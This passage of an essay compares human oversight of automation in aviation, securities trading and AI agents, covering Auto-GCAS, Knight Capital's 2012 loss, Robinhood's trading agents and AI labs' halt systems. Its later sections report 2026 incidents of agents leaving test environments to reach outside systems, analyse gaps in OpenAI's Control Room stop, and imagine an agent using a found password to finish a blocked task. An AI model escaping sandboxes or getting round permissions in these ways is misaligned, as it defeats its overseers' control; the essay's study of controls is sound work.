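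Auto-GCAS continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. It acts only when the aircraft is about to pass the last point from which it could still recover. Then it rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot, who can also interrupt the manoeuvre with a switch on the stick or turn the system off.

Its designers' first priority was to avoid causing harm and their second was to stay out of the pilot's way, with preventing collisions after both. This order makes sense because fighter pilots often dive towards the ground or fly close to it on purpose. A system that pulled up too early could ruin an attack or expose the aircraft to enemy fire. Pilots would soon switch it off, so it could no longer prevent crashes.

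Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, examined what made test pilots trust Auto-GCAS. Trust depended partly on how well the system avoided needless activations and on whether it pulled up the way a pilot would. Training also helped because it showed pilots how reliable the system was. These reasons all concern what Auto-GCAS does rather than how easily pilots can stop it. But the pilots always had an override, so the study can't show whether they would have trusted the system without one. Test pilots also know far more about how a system works than most of its later users.

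Operational pilots seem to judge Auto-GCAS similarly. *Examination of factors related to pilot acceptance behaviors* (2019) analysed a survey of 142 F-16 pilots and found a strong relationship between how useful they considered the system and how they used it. Ease of use had a weaker relationship with perceived usefulness. For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), Ho, Sadler and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots during the system's early service about its reputation, the stories they had heard and their own experience. Few pilots will ever need Auto-GCAS to save them, so these stories may be an important part of what they know about it.

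In one such case, made public in 2016, a student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness in a turn of up to 8.4 g, and the F-16 went into a steep dive. The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) describes how Auto-GCAS recovered the aircraft. The student would have died if the system had needed the student's approval.

MCAS and Auto-GCAS both moved the controls without the pilot's command, and pilots could switch both off. But F-16 pilots knew what Auto-GCAS was for, had seen it demonstrated in training and rarely saw it act without good reason. The pilot's override of Auto-GCAS is only a backup, since the system has to work when the pilot can do nothing, whereas Boeing's original safety case for MCAS depended on the pilot to stop it when it went wrong.

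### Passengers and the second pilot

Airline passengers give up all control when they board, but they still seem to want a person in the cockpit to have it. *New research indicates airline passengers are not ready for autonomous cockpits* (Dolan, 2018) describes experiments by Stephen Rice, Scott Winter and their colleagues in which people were much more willing to fly with a human pilot than with a fully automatic system. Bainbridge had already suggested in 1983 that the public would not accept some high-risk systems without a human component.

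Rice, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *What factors predict the type of person who is willing to fly*, note that many people would generally refuse to fly on a fully autonomous airliner but that a significant share would accept. In a survey of 1,506 people by Matt Vance of St. Louis University, 44% said they would be more likely than not to board an airliner with no pilot. The 355 respondents who read the aviation site AVweb were less willing than the others, according to AVweb's *Research*. Greater familiarity with flying therefore doesn't necessarily make people more comfortable without a pilot, though some of these readers are pilots and may not want software to replace them.

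Keeping one pilot might not reassure everyone either. In *Passenger Attitudes to Flying on a Single-Pilot Commercial Aircraft*, Stewart and Harris held four focus groups and then ran an online survey, and distrust of technology was among the concerns people raised. If the only pilot fell ill, the passengers would depend on the automation or on someone on the ground.

All these studies concern flights that nobody can yet book. In *How Nationality, Weather, Wind, and Distance Affect Consumer Willingness to Fly*, for example, Ragbir, Baugh and colleagues (2018) asked 161 volunteers from the United States and 137 from India about imagined flights in autonomous aircraft. People might change their minds if such flights were cheap and had a good record, as many passengers of driverless taxis seem to have done. The researchers in Undark also point out that the public may not know how much automation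 airliners already use, so some people who don't trust autopilots have probably flown under one for hours at a time.

Manufacturers have proposed keeping two pilots at the controls for take-off and landing but leaving one alone during cruise while the other rests. A further step would be to have only one pilot on board. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has said that any such change must at least maintain the current level of safety.

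In January 2025, EASA postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). That June, it published research concluding that flying with one pilot in current cockpits could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as flying with two. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the main risks as fatigue, drowsiness, pilot incapacitation and the loss of a colleague who checks the pilot's work.

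That headline goes a little too far, because EASA has left the question open. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) explains that the agency wants more research and new technology before it can recommend the change. Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* reports that European pilots' representatives, who have relevant expertise but also jobs to protect, welcomed the findings.

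Two people provide a useful check only if one of them can tell when the other is wrong and get the error corrected. On Air France 447, the second co-pilot noticed the dangerous climb within seconds, which a pilot alone might not have done, but he didn't make sure that his colleague corrected it. When he later took over the controls, the other pilot took them back almost immediately without saying so.

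### What carries over to AI agents

Certification would carry over best to AI agents if it tested how people actually respond. Regulators originally approved the MAX on the assumption that pilots would recognise a fault and react quickly. A maker of AI agents assumes something similar when it counts a stop control as protection against a bad payment. It could test this by planting a bad payment and seeing whether users stop it, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands to test approval prompts. An aircraft manufacturer, however, also has to satisfy a regulator, and in EASA's review of smaller crews, failure to demonstrate equal safety was enough to hold up the change.

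Incident reports need to include what people did. Before the Air France accident, the industry had exchanged information about blocked airspeed probes. Airbus and Air France had decided to replace the model involved, and the first aircraft got its new probes on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash. But BEA found that nobody had recognised from the reports how often crews failed to use the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Similarly, if an agent deletes the wrong files, a report should record whether the user saw a prompt, what it showed and how long the user took to answer. Otherwise the maker may fix the agent's mistake without learning that users can't catch such mistakes.

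Regular training could help too, but a predictable exercise won't teach people to deal with surprises. The Air France pilots had all practised losing their airspeed readings in a simulator, but in a scenario they expected. An employer who wants staff to catch an agent's errors would do better to plant a few in ordinary work, as Mitchell and colleagues propose, than to run the same drill every year. The experiment with 747 pilots also suggests that developers should practise tracking what a whole program is doing, since they may lose that habit long before they forget how to write a line of code.

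Most people who use agents won't get such training. Airlines can require pilots to return to the simulator, and regulators can ground those who don't, but nobody can require this of someone who uses an agent to book holidays. A product for the public therefore has to be safe with users who have never practised stopping it and may not know what it can do.

The success of Auto-GCAS will also be hard to repeat with AI agents. Auto-GCAS has one danger to prevent and can calculate the last moment at which a recovery will work, so it can wait until almost everyone would agree that it should act. An agent can cause harm in many ways, and often no physical quantity shows how close the harm is. Deleting a database, for example, may be harmless or disastrous depending on whether a backup exists. An automated check on an agent's actions must therefore step in earlier and on weaker evidence, so it will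 make more of the needless interventions that the designers of Auto-GCAS worked to avoid.

Aircraft also change slowly enough for people to learn how they behave. Airbus and Boeing have kept much the same approach to pilots' authority for decades, so knowing one model helps a pilot fly the next. Anthropic, by contrast, gave many Claude Code users one week's notice that auto mode would become their default. Boeing did not tell pilots when it changed how the 737's stabiliser behaved, and much of what the Lion Air pilots had learned on earlier 737s about stopping it no longer applied.

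## Finance and the controls on automated trading and advice

A trading program can send thousands of orders to a stock exchange within seconds. Nobody at the firm running it could approve them one by one, so the firm has to control the program in other ways. Private investors usually have time to look at a trade before it happens. They can decide how much to supervise and whether to leave their money to a fund manager, a program or an AI agent.

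### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in one of its programs cost it more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets, investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how the fault arose and why staff took 45 minutes to stop it.

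The program, SMARS, divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had updated it for a scheme that the New York Stock Exchange was launching that morning. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician missed one of the program's eight servers when copying the new code, and nobody checked the work.

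Orders that reached the eighth server therefore switched on Power Peg. A counter used to stop the function once it had bought or sold enough shares, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without testing Power Peg again, and the counter no longer stopped it. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at about 1,500 trades a second. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it didn't own.

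Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Soon after the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the positions were coming from.

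The technology team looked for the fault while SMARS was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which switched on Power Peg there too.

Like the pilots of Air France 447, Knight's staff could see that something was wrong but misunderstood it, and their response made the problem worse. Unlike a pilot, who must keep flying the aircraft, a broker can stop sending orders and look for the fault afterwards. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Staff may also have hesitated because a needless shutdown would have left customers' orders unfilled.

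An automatic limit would have been much faster. Knight built up an average of about $2.5 million of unwanted positions a second, so a control that enforced the account's $2 million limit could have acted almost at once. Another part of Knight already had a similar control. One of its trading groups used strategies that shut down automatically when they passed set limits on profit and loss.

### Limits, kill functions and halts

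The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that stop orders above a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also stop orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they repeat earlier orders. Software can apply these tests before an order leaves the firm. The broker must keep control of them, so customers can't switch them off.

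The rule had applied to Knight for about a year when SMARS failed. Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met it, after an assessment that mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. The assessment didn't cover what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The rule also requires the chief executive to certify each year that the controls comply, but Knight's chief executive had certified only that the firm had "processes" for complying, and nobody noticed the difference. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

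The penalty was less than 3% of what the fault had already cost. Knight therefore had a strong financial reason to want good controls, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. It also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

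A limit is also weaker if staff can override it. In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's systems blocked part of the order. For the rest, they showed the trader a pop-up with a long list of warnings, which could be dismissed without scrolling through it. The bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined the bank in 2024 and criticised it for lacking a hard block that would have rejected the whole order. The pop-up was in effect an approval prompt, and people often accept such prompts without reading them in full.

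If a bad order gets past the limits, the firm needs a way to stop trading. Since January 2018, European Union rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function, which can immediately cancel any or all of their unfilled orders on every exchange they use. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm or trader sent each order, which Knight's staff struggled to do. But a kill function can't reverse completed trades, and often a person has to decide to use it. At Knight's average pace, a 30-second delay would have added about $74 million of unwanted positions.

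Exchanges hold the last layer of control. American exchanges introduced market-wide halts after the crash of 1987, but these were not triggered on 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell about 9% during the day and recovered much of the loss within minutes, because the first halt required a fall of 10%. In Chicago, trading in one important futures contract paused automatically for five seconds, and prices there began to recover when it resumed. Some shares kept falling and briefly traded for a cent.

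The SEC and the exchanges then made the halts more sensitive. Trading now usually stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Exchanges also pause trading in an individual stock for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted range for 15 seconds. Market-wide halts occurred four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

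| Control | Who holds it | How fast it acts | How it came about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | Broker | Before an order reaches the exchange | SEC rule of 2010 |
| Kill function | Trading firm | At once, but often only after a person decides to use it | EU rules in force since 2018 |
| Pause in one share | Exchange | After 15 seconds at the edge of the permitted range | SEC and exchanges, after May 2010 |
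| Market-wide halt | Exchanges | As soon as the index falls far enough | SEC and exchanges, after 1987, and tightened after May 2010 |

Each layer deals with a different failure. A market-wide halt would have done little to stop Knight's error, because Knight was buying some shares and selling others, so the effects on an index would have partly cancelled out. A broker's limits can't prevent a crash in which thousands of firms each sell a modest amount. Unlike most forms of oversight, a halt also gives people time to think.

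Regulators were involved in all four controls, and several followed a crash. Firms, including Knight, also had some controls of their own, but customers seem to have played little part. Someone buying a few shares through a broker had no practical way to find out whether the broker had connected its limits to its order system.

### When investors can only switch

Private investors often readily give up control of individual trades. In an experiment at the University of Mannheim, students chose whether an algorithm or a human manager would invest for them. The manager in each session was the participant who scored highest on a test of financial knowledge and numeracy. In each round, the algorithm and the manager separately chose between a bond that paid €3 and a share that paid either €5 or €1. The share was more likely to pay €5 in some blocks of six rounds than in others, and the algorithm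 and the manager had to infer from the results which kind of block they were in. The investors couldn't change these decisions, but they could switch between the algorithm and the manager after each block.

When the algorithm and the manager charged the same fee, 56% of investors started with the algorithm. The proportion fell to 44% around the middle of the experiment and ended at 63%. Price had a much larger effect. When the fees differed, more than 80% of investors chose the cheaper option. After mistakes, they were no quicker to abandon the algorithm than to abandon the manager.

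This result differs from those of the original experiments on algorithm aversion, perhaps partly because these investors, unlike Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasters, couldn't rely on their own judgement instead. People may object less to an algorithm when the alternative is to depend on someone else. The Mannheim investors were also young, and the researchers told them the odds and let them watch every decision. Customers of a real fund can rarely do that.

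Being able to switch gave the investors actual control over who managed their money, but they didn't use it very well. When fees were equal, they switched 203 times, although the results so far gave them good reason to on only 109 occasions, and they switched on 57% of those. Investors reacted to how much the algorithm and the manager had earned, with little regard for whether either had made sensible decisions. Yet luck was the main reason in 65% of the cases where one beat the other over six rounds. A customer who leaves a fund after a bad quarter may make the same mistake.

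*Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms* (Gaudeul and Giannetti, 2023) reports a three-week experiment with an artificial stock market. There too, whether people adopted a trading algorithm depended mainly on how well they had done alone compared with when the algorithm traded for them.

But people who are willing to use automated investment services don't always use them. In a representative survey of 2,061 German adults, only 29% had heard of investment algorithms. Of those who had, 48% said they would choose an algorithm over a human manager to invest an imaginary €20,000, but only 7% used a robo-adviser, an automated service that recommends or manages investments. Some of the others may have been reluctant to give up control, but many probably kept the bank or fund they already had.

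### Approving a portfolio with one click

Some robo-advisers leave the final decision to the investor. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019) studied what happened when a brokerage introduced one of these. Investors who had held few different shares diversified, and their portfolios became less volatile and earned better returns.

In the 2018 version of their paper, D'Acunto and colleagues describe the tool as a free service from an Indian broker. It used three years of prices for a client's shares and up to 15 others to calculate a mix with the best expected return for its risk. A chart compared this mix with the client's current portfolio, and the client could then place all the necessary trades with one click.

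Approving all the trades with a single click may have helped clients diversify. D'Acunto and colleagues suggest that a client with a human adviser has to approve many separate trades and may worry about each one. They say the discussion can "quickly lead to paralysis". The tool presented the whole change at once, much as Mitchell and colleagues recommend for AI agents. Clients who had held only one or two different shares roughly doubled the number they held.

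But clients could click without understanding what they were approving. Because the tool used only three years of prices, it was likely to favour shares that had recently risen a lot. The broker let clients read how the calculation worked, but those who didn't were unlikely to spot this weakness. The tool also helped clients who already held more than ten different shares less than it helped others. They traded more after using it, but their average performance didn't improve.

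To separate the tool's effects from existing differences between users and non-users, D'Acunto and colleagues used days when the broker's advisers phoned clients to promote it. They compared clients who used the tool during the call with clients who didn't pick up, and the results supported their main findings. This is better than comparing users with everyone else, but it leaves out clients who answered and declined. The users had all agreed to try the tool, while some of those who missed the call would have refused.

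D'Acunto and colleagues argue that giving investors the final say on trades can help them overcome algorithm aversion, but also leaves them free to trade too much. They didn't compare the tool with one that traded without permission, so the study can't show whether the power to approve trades attracted anyone. They cite a 2015 survey by the investment company BlackRock in which people's main reasons for choosing robo-advisers included convenience, simplicity and not having anyone push products on them.

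Other services combine software with a human adviser. *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?* examines one from the investment company Vanguard. The service invests clients' money mostly in cheap index funds and charges an advisory fee of 0.30% or less. In separate research, Alberto Rossi and Stephen Utkus found that even clients of robo-advisers value being able to contact a person. The Mannheim students similarly saw algorithms more as an aid to fund managers than as a replacement for them.

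A human adviser may make clients feel more in control without checking the software's trades, for example by helping a client work out whether she can afford to retire at 60. Waymo's remote staff, by contrast, help a car whether or not its passenger notices a problem. To provide similar oversight, an adviser would need both the responsibility for finding the software's mistakes and the information to do so.

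### Agents that trade and pay

In May 2026, the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents to a brokerage account. It launched a credit card for agents on the same day (Robinhood, 2026). Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) lists launches of rival tools by Public, Coinbase and SoFi between the end of March and late June.

Robinhood later added agents that customers can set up in its own app. About 200,000 customers have opened accounts for agents, and the agents have traded more than $1.6 billion, according to company figures reported by Finder. That is about $8,000 of trading per account. The amount at risk could be much smaller, because the same $1,000 counts again each time an agent trades it.

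*Robinhood's Put institutional power to work* advertises these agents with "You stay in control". Customers keep the agent's money in a separate account. They also review each trade before the agent places it, unless they turn approvals off. The same page warns that AI-driven strategies may "be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". Both statements can be true for a customer who approves every trade, but one who turns approvals off has only the separate account and their own monitoring to rely on.

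According to Finder, Robinhood is still introducing the approvals for outside agents such as Claude and ChatGPT. *Robinhood's Trading with your agent* warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it not to ask. For the credit card, customers choose whether to approve purchases, and they set a spending limit that the agent can't change.

Approval can also defeat the purpose of having an agent. One of Robinhood's examples is a collector whose agent buys a new pair of trainers as soon as the price drops below $300. If the collector is asleep when the agent asks for permission, someone else may get the trainers. Robinhood also plans to let agents trade continuously, which would be difficult for anyone who approves each trade. Customers who want what Robinhood advertises therefore have a good reason to turn approvals off.

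Many people still say they want these controls. Blackbox's *The Delegation Contract* reports a poll of 1,050 consumers in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan, in which 47% wanted to approve every financial transaction and 77% preferred human approval before an agent acts. The poll also found that 78% would trust an agent more if it had a "Verified AI Agent" feature, but Sumsub, which commissioned the poll, sells identity checks. The questions were also hypothetical.

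The poll suggests one reason people want to approve an agent's actions. Only 39% trusted existing rules to protect them if an agent made a mistake, and Blackbox describes the approval step as a kind of insurance. If this is right, customers might give up some approvals in return for a promise to refund losses from an agent's mistakes. Blackbox didn't test this, but a firm could easily do so by offering the refund to a random half of its customers and comparing how many in each half keep approvals on.

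Robinhood makes customers responsible for their agents' trades and says it does not supervise or audit the agents. In June 2026, seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent the SEC 13 questions about agents that trade for customers. Finder reports that they worried brokers could avoid the usual investor protections by describing agents as third-party tools.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, has become more specific about agents over the past year. In December 2025, FINRA's *GenAI* suggested that firms consider where to put a "human in the loop" and how to restrict what agents can do. The next month, Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* listed agents that execute trades among those firms were beginning to explore. FINRA's latest annual report, published in December 2026, suggests keeping agents out of trading, payment and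 account-modification systems altogether. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) says the report also recommends detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down, which is close to what Knight's staff lacked.

FINRA presented these as suggestions for brokerage firms, not as a ban. Oddly, a cautious broker might deny its own agent access to the trading system while selling customers a way to connect theirs. The broker's mistakes could affect thousands of clients, which is a good reason for stricter controls, but it also has specialists who can test and monitor an agent, while most customers have neither the skill nor the time to do so.

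### Controls that work when nobody is watching

Robinhood's products combine controls that need a customer's attention with others that work without it.

| Control | Does the customer need to pay attention when the agent acts? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each trade or purchase | Yes | The customer approves a bad one |
| Notification of each trade | Yes | The trade has already happened |
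| Button to disconnect the agent | Yes | The agent does harm before the customer presses it |
| Separate trading account | No | The agent loses the money in it |
| Card spending limit | No | The agent wastes money below the limit |

Suppose a customer with $50,000 in savings puts $2,000 in an agent's account, turns off approvals and goes to bed. The agent misreads an instruction and spends all $2,000 on a stock that falls 30% when the market opens. The customer wakes up to notifications and a $600 loss. The notifications and the disconnect button could not prevent the loss while the customer was asleep, but the other $48,000 was never at risk because it was outside the agent's account.

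How well the separate account protects a customer still depends on how much they choose to deposit at the start. A customer who deposits $40,000 to avoid topping up the account later loses most of the protection. The account also limits only what the agent can spend. According to Finder, an outside agent can trade in only one of a customer's Robinhood accounts but can read data from all of them, including balances and order history.

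Human attention is still useful for catching mistakes that a spending limit can't prevent. A $300 cap prevents an agent from spending $3,000 on trainers, but not from buying the wrong size. The customer could catch that mistake if the approval prompt showed the size. Customers using SoFi's tool, Composer, apply their attention earlier, by reviewing a strategy before the tool carries it out.

The House members also asked the SEC about herding, in which many agents trained on similar data make the same trade at once. No individual customer could see this danger, because each might approve a sale that looks sensible while the sales together cause a crash. An exchange's automatic pause would take effect without any action by customers. It would give people and firms time to step in, but prices could start falling again when trading resumed if nobody had changed the agents' instructions.

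## Who decides what controls AI agents have

Robinhood built a control that lets customers cap an AI agent's spending on a Robinhood credit card. Customers may have asked for it, a regulator may have pressed for it, or Robinhood may have wanted to avoid disputes over agents' mistakes. The product would look the same in each case, so it doesn't show why Robinhood built the control. Better evidence is what happened shortly before a company or legislature chose a control, and who can use the control afterwards.

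Individual users influence these controls mainly through their habits. Few can negotiate with an agent's maker, but the maker can see what they do. Anthropic made auto mode the default after finding that people approved almost everything or switched the checks off. Those users got a new kind of oversight because they had stopped using the old one, rather than because they insisted on control. Companies that buy agents for their staff have more bargaining power.

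### What companies want and what they pay for

In July and August 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat asked companies whether they would let agents change production systems without human review if the changes had passed automated tests. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that answers became much more cautious within a month.

| Survey answer | July | August |
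|---|---|---|
| Allows some unreviewed production changes, or is building towards it (firms deploying agents) | 75% | 56% |
| Expects to keep human approval (firms deploying agents) | 20% | 42% |
| Expects human review to be the area of reliability spending that grows most | 31% | 30% |
| Expects automated evaluation to be that area | 19% | 21% |

The 56% consists of 32% who already allow unreviewed changes, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes, and 24% who are still working towards allowing them.

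The August survey had 140 respondents, and 16% worked at organisations without autonomous agents, so the 42% represents only about 50 people. VentureBeat surveyed a different self-selected group of readers and panel members each month. The August group included more people with the final say on buying AI (53%, up from 44%). This should have raised the figure rather than lowered it, because those buyers were more permissive than respondents as a whole in both months. Among them, the share allowing or building towards unreviewed changes fell from 88% to 61%.

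The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools also rose in the same month, from 31% to 59%. Large companies rarely adopt tools that fast, so part of the rise probably reflects some other difference between the two groups that answered. That difference could also explain part of the move towards human approval.

Nobody knows what caused the change. Bad experiences are a plausible cause. Among respondents whose organisations test AI before release, 61% said that at least one agent or feature had passed the tests in the past year and then failed in front of customers. But failures spread over a year don't easily explain a change between July and August. Plumb rules out an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development, because it appeared in September.

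The share of firms that expected to keep human approval doubled, but no more firms expected human review to be where their spending would grow most. This may be because firms that cancelled plans to remove their reviewers already had reviewers. The question also asked only which area would grow most, so firms could also have been planning to spend more on review. But agents let a firm make more changes. If the number of changes doubles and the same five people approve them, each change gets half as much of their time, even though the firm has kept human approval.

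A much larger survey found a similar mixture of wishes. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports that the research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 3,600 decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. For each of five kinds of AI, between 54% and 59% said their teams' systems could act within set rules without routine review or complete whole processes without human approval. These figures reflect what respondents believe about their own teams' systems, and some may be wrong.

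In the same survey, 87% said their company needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI. The same percentage said AI projects needed faster authorisation to stay competitive. Of those who wanted faster authorisation, 91% also wanted more effective control, or about 79% of everyone surveyed. These two aims are compatible if a company replaces many weak approvals with a few good ones. They also give vendors a strong incentive to sell software that approves things automatically.

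Companies do spend money on control. Security, privacy, governance and compliance were the most common area of heavy AI investment, at 47%, but that category is so broad that a company could spend most of the money on written policies. Among companies that had deployed or expanded AI quickly, 25% reported losing visibility or control, or losing track of agents' permissions. These buyers have a direct interest in controls that work because they are the ones who lose control.

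A company that wants a human to approve an agent's changes to production systems can usually arrange this without the agent's maker. It can require a manager to sign off on each release, as many software companies did before they had agents. Buyers therefore have the most influence over controls at the boundary between an agent and their own systems, and much less over how the maker trains its models or how quickly the maker can stop a model that misbehaves in the maker's own laboratory.

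### OpenAI's halt system

During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed several incidents in which agents left their test environments and got into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's first large response came in August. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes tighter sandboxes, network access and permissions across the company's research systems, and a pause in its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

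The halt system followed on 9 November, according to OpenAI's list of safety announcements. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, including jobs that run agents in training and testing. When monitoring software raises an alarm and OpenAI decides to intervene, Control Room stops the model's output within 35 seconds.

The 35 seconds are counted from the decision, so if staff take ten minutes to read an alert and agree on what to do, the agent has ten minutes and 35 seconds to act. Knight Capital's faulty program would have made more than 50,000 trades in 35 seconds alone. An agent generally acts more slowly than a trading program, but a laboratory can run many agents at once.

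OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI's models now train without live internet access. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, adds that the training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This avoids the slowest step, waiting for a person to respond, but only for problems that software can recognise.

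Control Room also stops model output if Control Room itself fails. With many other stop controls, the machine keeps running if the button breaks. Under OpenAI's design, a fault in the safety system will interrupt harmless research. A laboratory can accept such interruptions to its own experiments, but a hospital that relied on an agent to order medicines might not, because stopping the agent could also be dangerous.

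Customers are unlikely to be the main reason for all this. Control Room covers OpenAI's research, so customers can't use it to stop an agent, and it can't be a selling point the way an approval button can. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the related monitoring system announced in August adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and that OpenAI says it won't bill customers for it. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to eliminate costs like this, but OpenAI has accepted this one, at least for its riskiest work.

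The law may have played a part. In May 2026, months before the August changes, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how its safety practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers some internal uses of models where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight, so OpenAI already had to think about the problem and describe its approach. But the company could still choose its own methods, and it built the halt system only after the incidents.

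The sequence of events suggests that the incidents were the main reason OpenAI introduced Control Room. OpenAI changed its research controls in August because a model had reached outside systems. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, and introduced Control Room less than six weeks after that pause ended. OpenAI gives a different reason, which is that the risks grow as its models become more powerful. That may well be true, and engineers may have begun planning a central stop before anything went wrong.

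OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that an aspiration and accepts that such arguments are hard to make rigorous for AI. A good safety case for Control Room would have to cover the time before the decision as well as the 35 seconds after it, perhaps by staging a breakout without warning the staff on duty.

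### Microsoft's code and Nadella's rule

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its in-house models on 14 September 2026. Its central idea is that people matter more than AI (Gibson, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, 2026). The draft ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and the completion of its task (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). It requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than get around a rule.

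Suppose an agent is updating a shop's prices and finds that it lacks permission to edit one file. Under the code, it should stop and report the problem, even if it could find a password that would let it finish. Many customers would agree with this rule but still be annoyed when it left the update they asked for unfinished.

Microsoft's code of conduct for AI models hasn't yet changed any agent, because the company had not used the draft in training. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the 37-page document is meant to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond. It could eventually affect many people, because Microsoft builds one of its in-house models into its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot.

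It is hard to attribute Microsoft's AI code of conduct to customers, a particular incident or a particular law. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) links it to growing concern within the industry about keeping future AI under human control. In an interview for Herrera's *Microsoft AI chief* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, also called for the leading laboratories to coordinate on safety and disclose their models' capabilities to third parties. A company mainly trying to please buyers would have less reason to ask its competitors to join in, though it might do so if it feared losing out to less careful competitors or hoped to influence future regulation.

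Less than four weeks later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed a different kind of control. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026) advises organisations to assume that any model they use may be compromised, and to contain it from the start. He says someone with the right authority must be able to halt a model at any moment, even partway through a task.

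The code relies on the model to accept a shutdown, while Nadella's rule has to work even when the model doesn't cooperate. Nadella therefore wants the controls on what a model can reach and do to be outside the model. He traces this to a security principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. Narayanan and Kapoor also want the limits outside the system, though they are much less worried about superintelligence than Nadella's title suggests he is.

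Nadella is also wary of using one model to watch another. Organisations can and should do it, he writes, but they may end up with one opaque model inside an opaque layer of software, watched by another opaque model. This criticism applies to auto mode's check, which is itself an AI model, but not to a sandbox or a spending limit. Nadella wants every important action to leave a record that people can read and nobody can alter, so that investigators don't have to rely on a model's account of what it did.

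Nadella's advice is aimed at companies that use AI, and some of it suits Microsoft commercially. He tells them not to depend on a single model, and Microsoft sells access to models from several makers. He also tells them to set their own controls, and Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* describes tools for testing and controlling agents, which the company says customers need in a more complex technical and regulatory environment. Nadella may be responding to customers' worries, adding to them, or both.

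The incidents probably influenced the timing of Nadella's essay. The essay names none of them, but Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026) presents it in the context of recent disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI. Nadella also asks companies to tell the people affected when a system fails and to share which controls failed, a request that makes most sense when many people are already thinking about failures.

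The rule is only a recommendation. It gives an authorised person the power to stop an agent but doesn't require that person to be watching, and it doesn't cover what happens to half-finished work. If someone stops an agent halfway through moving customer records to a new database, the shop may be left with some records in each. A good stop control would finish or reverse the current step first, but that gives a misbehaving agent more time to act.

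### What Article 14 requires

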